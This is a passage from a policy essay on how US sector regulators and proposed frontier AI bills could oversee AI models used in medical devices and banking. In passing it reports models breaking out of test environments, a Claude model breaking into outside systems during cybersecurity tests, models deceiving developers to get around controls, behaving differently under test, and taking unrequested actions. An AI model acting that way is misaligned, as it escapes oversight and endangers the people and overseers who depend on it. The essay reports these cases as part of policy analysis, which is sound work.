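In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to the model fail once it is retired. The FDA took 85 days to clear UpDoc's insulin app. A device maker that needed a new clearance for a replacement model could therefore lose the old model before the FDA finished its review, even if it applied on the day it received the notice. Anthropic also publishes a tentative earliest retirement date for each active model, which would give the device maker some earlier warning. For Claude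 Fable 5.2 that date is 9 November 2027, a year after its release.

The notice period used to be longer. In an older version of its *Model Deprecations* page, whose latest entry is from September 2024, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice for most models and a guaranteed availability date. It gave about six months when it announced the retirement of Claude 3 Opus in June 2025, but every notice since December 2025 has been between 60 and 62 days. If customers in regulated sectors had much leverage, the notice period should have grown.

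The software and services around a model can change even when the model stays the same. In October 2026, Anthropic changed the latest version of its programming interface, removing the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. A maker that had relied on those settings for more repeatable answers would have to stay on an older version or find another way to get them. Claude models offered through some cloud companies also have separate retirement schedules.

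Large hospitals and banks may have negotiated better terms in private, but outsiders cannot check. The public terms do show that suppliers accept stricter conditions when a law requires them. OpenAI's old terms barred customers from processing protected health information unless they had signed a healthcare addendum, because US health privacy law requires a contract with anyone who handles such data on a hospital's behalf. A clause from an OpenAI data agreement, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Processing Requirements Clause in Contracts*, commits the company to cooperate with customer audits where the law requires them. These audits cover how OpenAI handles the customer's data, so customers could not use them to examine how the model behaves.

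A regulator that wants to influence suppliers should therefore prescribe the contract terms itself, as the EU AI Act partly does, instead of relying on product makers to negotiate them. For example, it could require access to the model for safety tests or a notice period long enough for retesting.

The healthcare addendum also shows why suppliers may not extend such terms to everyone. Only customers who handle health data have to sign it, so the student with the homework chatbot gains nothing. Suppliers can confine notice periods, audits and paperwork to one sector more easily than changes to the model itself. If hospitals demanded a model that stops reliably when told, and a supplier trained its main model to do so, every customer would probably benefit. There seems to be no public evidence that a sector gate has caused such a change.

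### Conflicting demands and scarce experts

Even if the gates had this leverage, sector regulators might make incompatible demands of the same supplier. The FDA might want an old model to keep running until it has authorised the new one, while bank examiners might want the old model withdrawn as soon as someone finds a security flaw in it. The supplier could maintain both versions, but that would cost more and leave the flaw in the version used for patients.

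Most alignment requirements would not conflict in this way because they concern the product. A hospital can give an agent read-only access, and a bank can cap another agent's refunds at $200, without changing the shared model. Regulators would mainly have to agree on requirements that affect the supplier directly, such as notice periods and the format of test results.

Each regulator would also need people who can judge the evidence. If two specialists spent a week checking scope and human override for each of the 331 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2025, the agency would need about 15 full-time specialists. That is affordable, but other regulators would recruit from the same small group, and AI companies can pay more. A central team could lend its experts to the sector regulators. An earlier draft bill, described by the Institute for Law & AI, would have given the Center for AI Standards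 and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, $100 million a year. At $400,000 a person, including equipment and overheads, that would pay for 250 people.

Experts cannot help much if the rules are out of date. Stanley (2026) writes in an American Banker opinion article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, that US bank regulators have signalled that generative and agentic AI are advancing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical. This is a good reason to avoid naming particular benchmarks in regulations, but not to go without requirements altogether. A rule that staff must be able to stop an agent, for example, will still make sense when the agent's model is five generations newer.

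### Industry influence and political pressure

Companies will try to shape any requirement that affects their sales. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and foundation model providers, wants standards for evaluating generative AI devices to be developed in close collaboration with industry and standards bodies, "not by FDA alone". Industry knows its products best, but that didn't make it safe for the FAA to delegate much of its checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing.

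A central AI regulator would have this problem too. It would deal with a few very rich companies, which might find one agency easier to influence than a dozen. A central scheme can also give private assessors a conflict of interest. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills before Congress, the largest AI developers would choose and hire the outside organisations that assess them. Before 2008, bond issuers also chose and paid the credit rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many mortgage bonds that later failed. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists two safeguards. The government would license the assessors, and Congress's audit office would report every year on their independence.

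Sector requirements are also exposed to political pressure. The FDA loosened its policy on clinical decision software in January 2026, and the bank agencies replaced SR 11-7 in April, both without a vote in Congress. Agencies could drop an alignment requirement just as easily if it existed only in guidance. A statute would be harder to undo, though legislators also back down, as the EU's did when they postponed its high-risk rules.

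Federal policy on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, has become stricter over the same period. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review before release and stated that it did not create mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration's later actions amount to a de facto licensing regime. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A future president could abandon these policies, and the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office asks the administration to work with Congress on a statutory framework.

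### Delay

A stricter gate can cause deaths by keeping a good product away from patients. Suppose software that detects strokes would prevent 100 deaths a year, and extra alignment tests delay it by three months. The delay then leads to 25 deaths. Suppose also that one such product in ten has a hidden fault that would kill 300 people before anyone noticed, and that the tests would catch it. The tests would save an average of 30 lives per product, slightly more than the 25 lost to the delay. If only one product in twenty had such a fault, the tests would save an average of 15 lives and do more harm than good.

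Nobody knows how long each test would really take, but the quickest tests are the easiest to justify. An engineer may need only a day to check that an alarm-sorting agent has no command for deleting alarms. A randomised trial might take a year, so the FDA should have a specific reason to demand one. The Chamber warns that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay access to useful tools.

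### Sector-led and central regulation

The British government made the best-known case for relying on existing regulators in its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It asked them to apply five principles, including safety, transparency and accountability, in their own fields. It proposed no new AI regulator and at first gave the principles no legal force. The government argued that the risk depends on the setting, which the sector's regulator understands best. For example, a detail invented by an AI system is harmless in a bedtime story but may be dangerous in a patient's record.

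The approach needed more than principles. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help regulators build their AI skills, a small sum to share among many agencies. In July 2024 the next government said it would seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models, which no sector regulator supervises.

Supporters of a frontier AI regulator in the United States start with the developers of frontier AI. Representative Sara Jacobs argues that companies "write their own rules while their own models break out of test environments" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff wants a law requiring independent monitors inside every AI company (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

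Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would give a standards body a larger role. Her plan, outlined in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write enforceable standards with other federal agencies. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards.

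### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican in the House | Senator Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
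| Who assesses models | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Control over release | Government safety standards, and power to block a release | Approval required before every release of an advanced model | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before release. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, a power that no sector gate comes close to having.

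None of the bills is likely to take effect soon. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and Schiff announced the MONITOR Act only on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its current term ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to start again. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If a president signed it in March 2027, that would be September 2028, a month after the EU's rules for AI in regulated products take effect. Until then, US regulators will have to handle AI products with the existing gates alone.

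Even after that, a frontier law might not reach the companies that use the models. A draft bill that circulated in June did not directly cover most of them, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act focused on catastrophic risks, which it defined as risks of a single incident causing at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The insulin app's misread glucose readings would not meet that definition, so the FDA would still have to find the fault.

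### What a general regulator could see

A sector regulator usually first sees a model inside a product somebody wants to sell. A general regulator could examine it months earlier, while its developer is still training it or using it internally. For example, an evaluator inside Anthropic could have checked whether the 2026 cybersecurity tests were connected to the internet before Claude broke into outside systems.

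The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows what such a regulator might learn. It would require developers to report loss of control. They would also have to report cases where a model deceived its developer to get around controls, if the deception happened outside a designed test and showed that catastrophic risk had materially increased. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from internal use. These reports concern the model's disposition, which sector gates barely test. An evaluator with access to records of internal use could also compare a model's behaviour there with its behaviour in tests, which none of the three gates requires.

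A general regulator could also combine weak signals from different sectors. Suppose hospitals, aircraft maintenance firms and banks each normally report one serious incident a quarter involving a particular model, and then all three report three in the same quarter. If the incidents are independent, a single sector would see three or more by chance in about 8% of quarters, so its regulator might reasonably wait. The three sectors together would see nine or more by chance in only about 0.4% of quarters. But a regulator can add up the reports only if they name the model and its version, which the public record of UpDoc's clearance does not.

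### Combining general and sector evidence

A sensible division of labour would have the developer provide evidence about the model once, and each product maker provide evidence about its own use of the model. For the hospital's alarm-sorting agent, it could work like this:

| Evidence | Who provides it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model takes unrequested actions across many tasks | Model developer | General regulator |
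| Whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test | Model developer | General regulator |
| Whether the product lets the model remove an alarm | Product maker | FDA |
| Whether nurses can see every alarm and switch the agent off | Product maker, with hospitals | FDA |
| Incidents in use, with the model's version | Product maker and model developer | Both regulators |

This would avoid some repeated work. If 100 makers each spent $450,000 a year retesting the same supplier's monthly updates, as in the earlier example, together they would spend $45 million a year. If shared tests of the model replaced a third of that work, they would save $15 million a year, minus the cost of the shared tests. The FDA's proposed master files could be used to pass on the results, but filing would have to be compulsory, because otherwise suppliers could keep bad results private.

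Sector reviewers could easily trust the general evidence too much. A model that takes an unauthorised action in 1 of every 10,000 tasks might pass a general test comfortably. If it handled 1,000 alarms a day in a hospital ward, it would take such an action about once every ten days. The FDA would still need to ask what the model could do then, and whether a nurse would notice.

The two regulators would also have to coordinate before stopping a model. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, without notice if the danger was too urgent to give it. If the insulin app used that model, patients could suddenly lose the app's conversational part. The FDA could prepare by requiring every such device to have a tested fallback.
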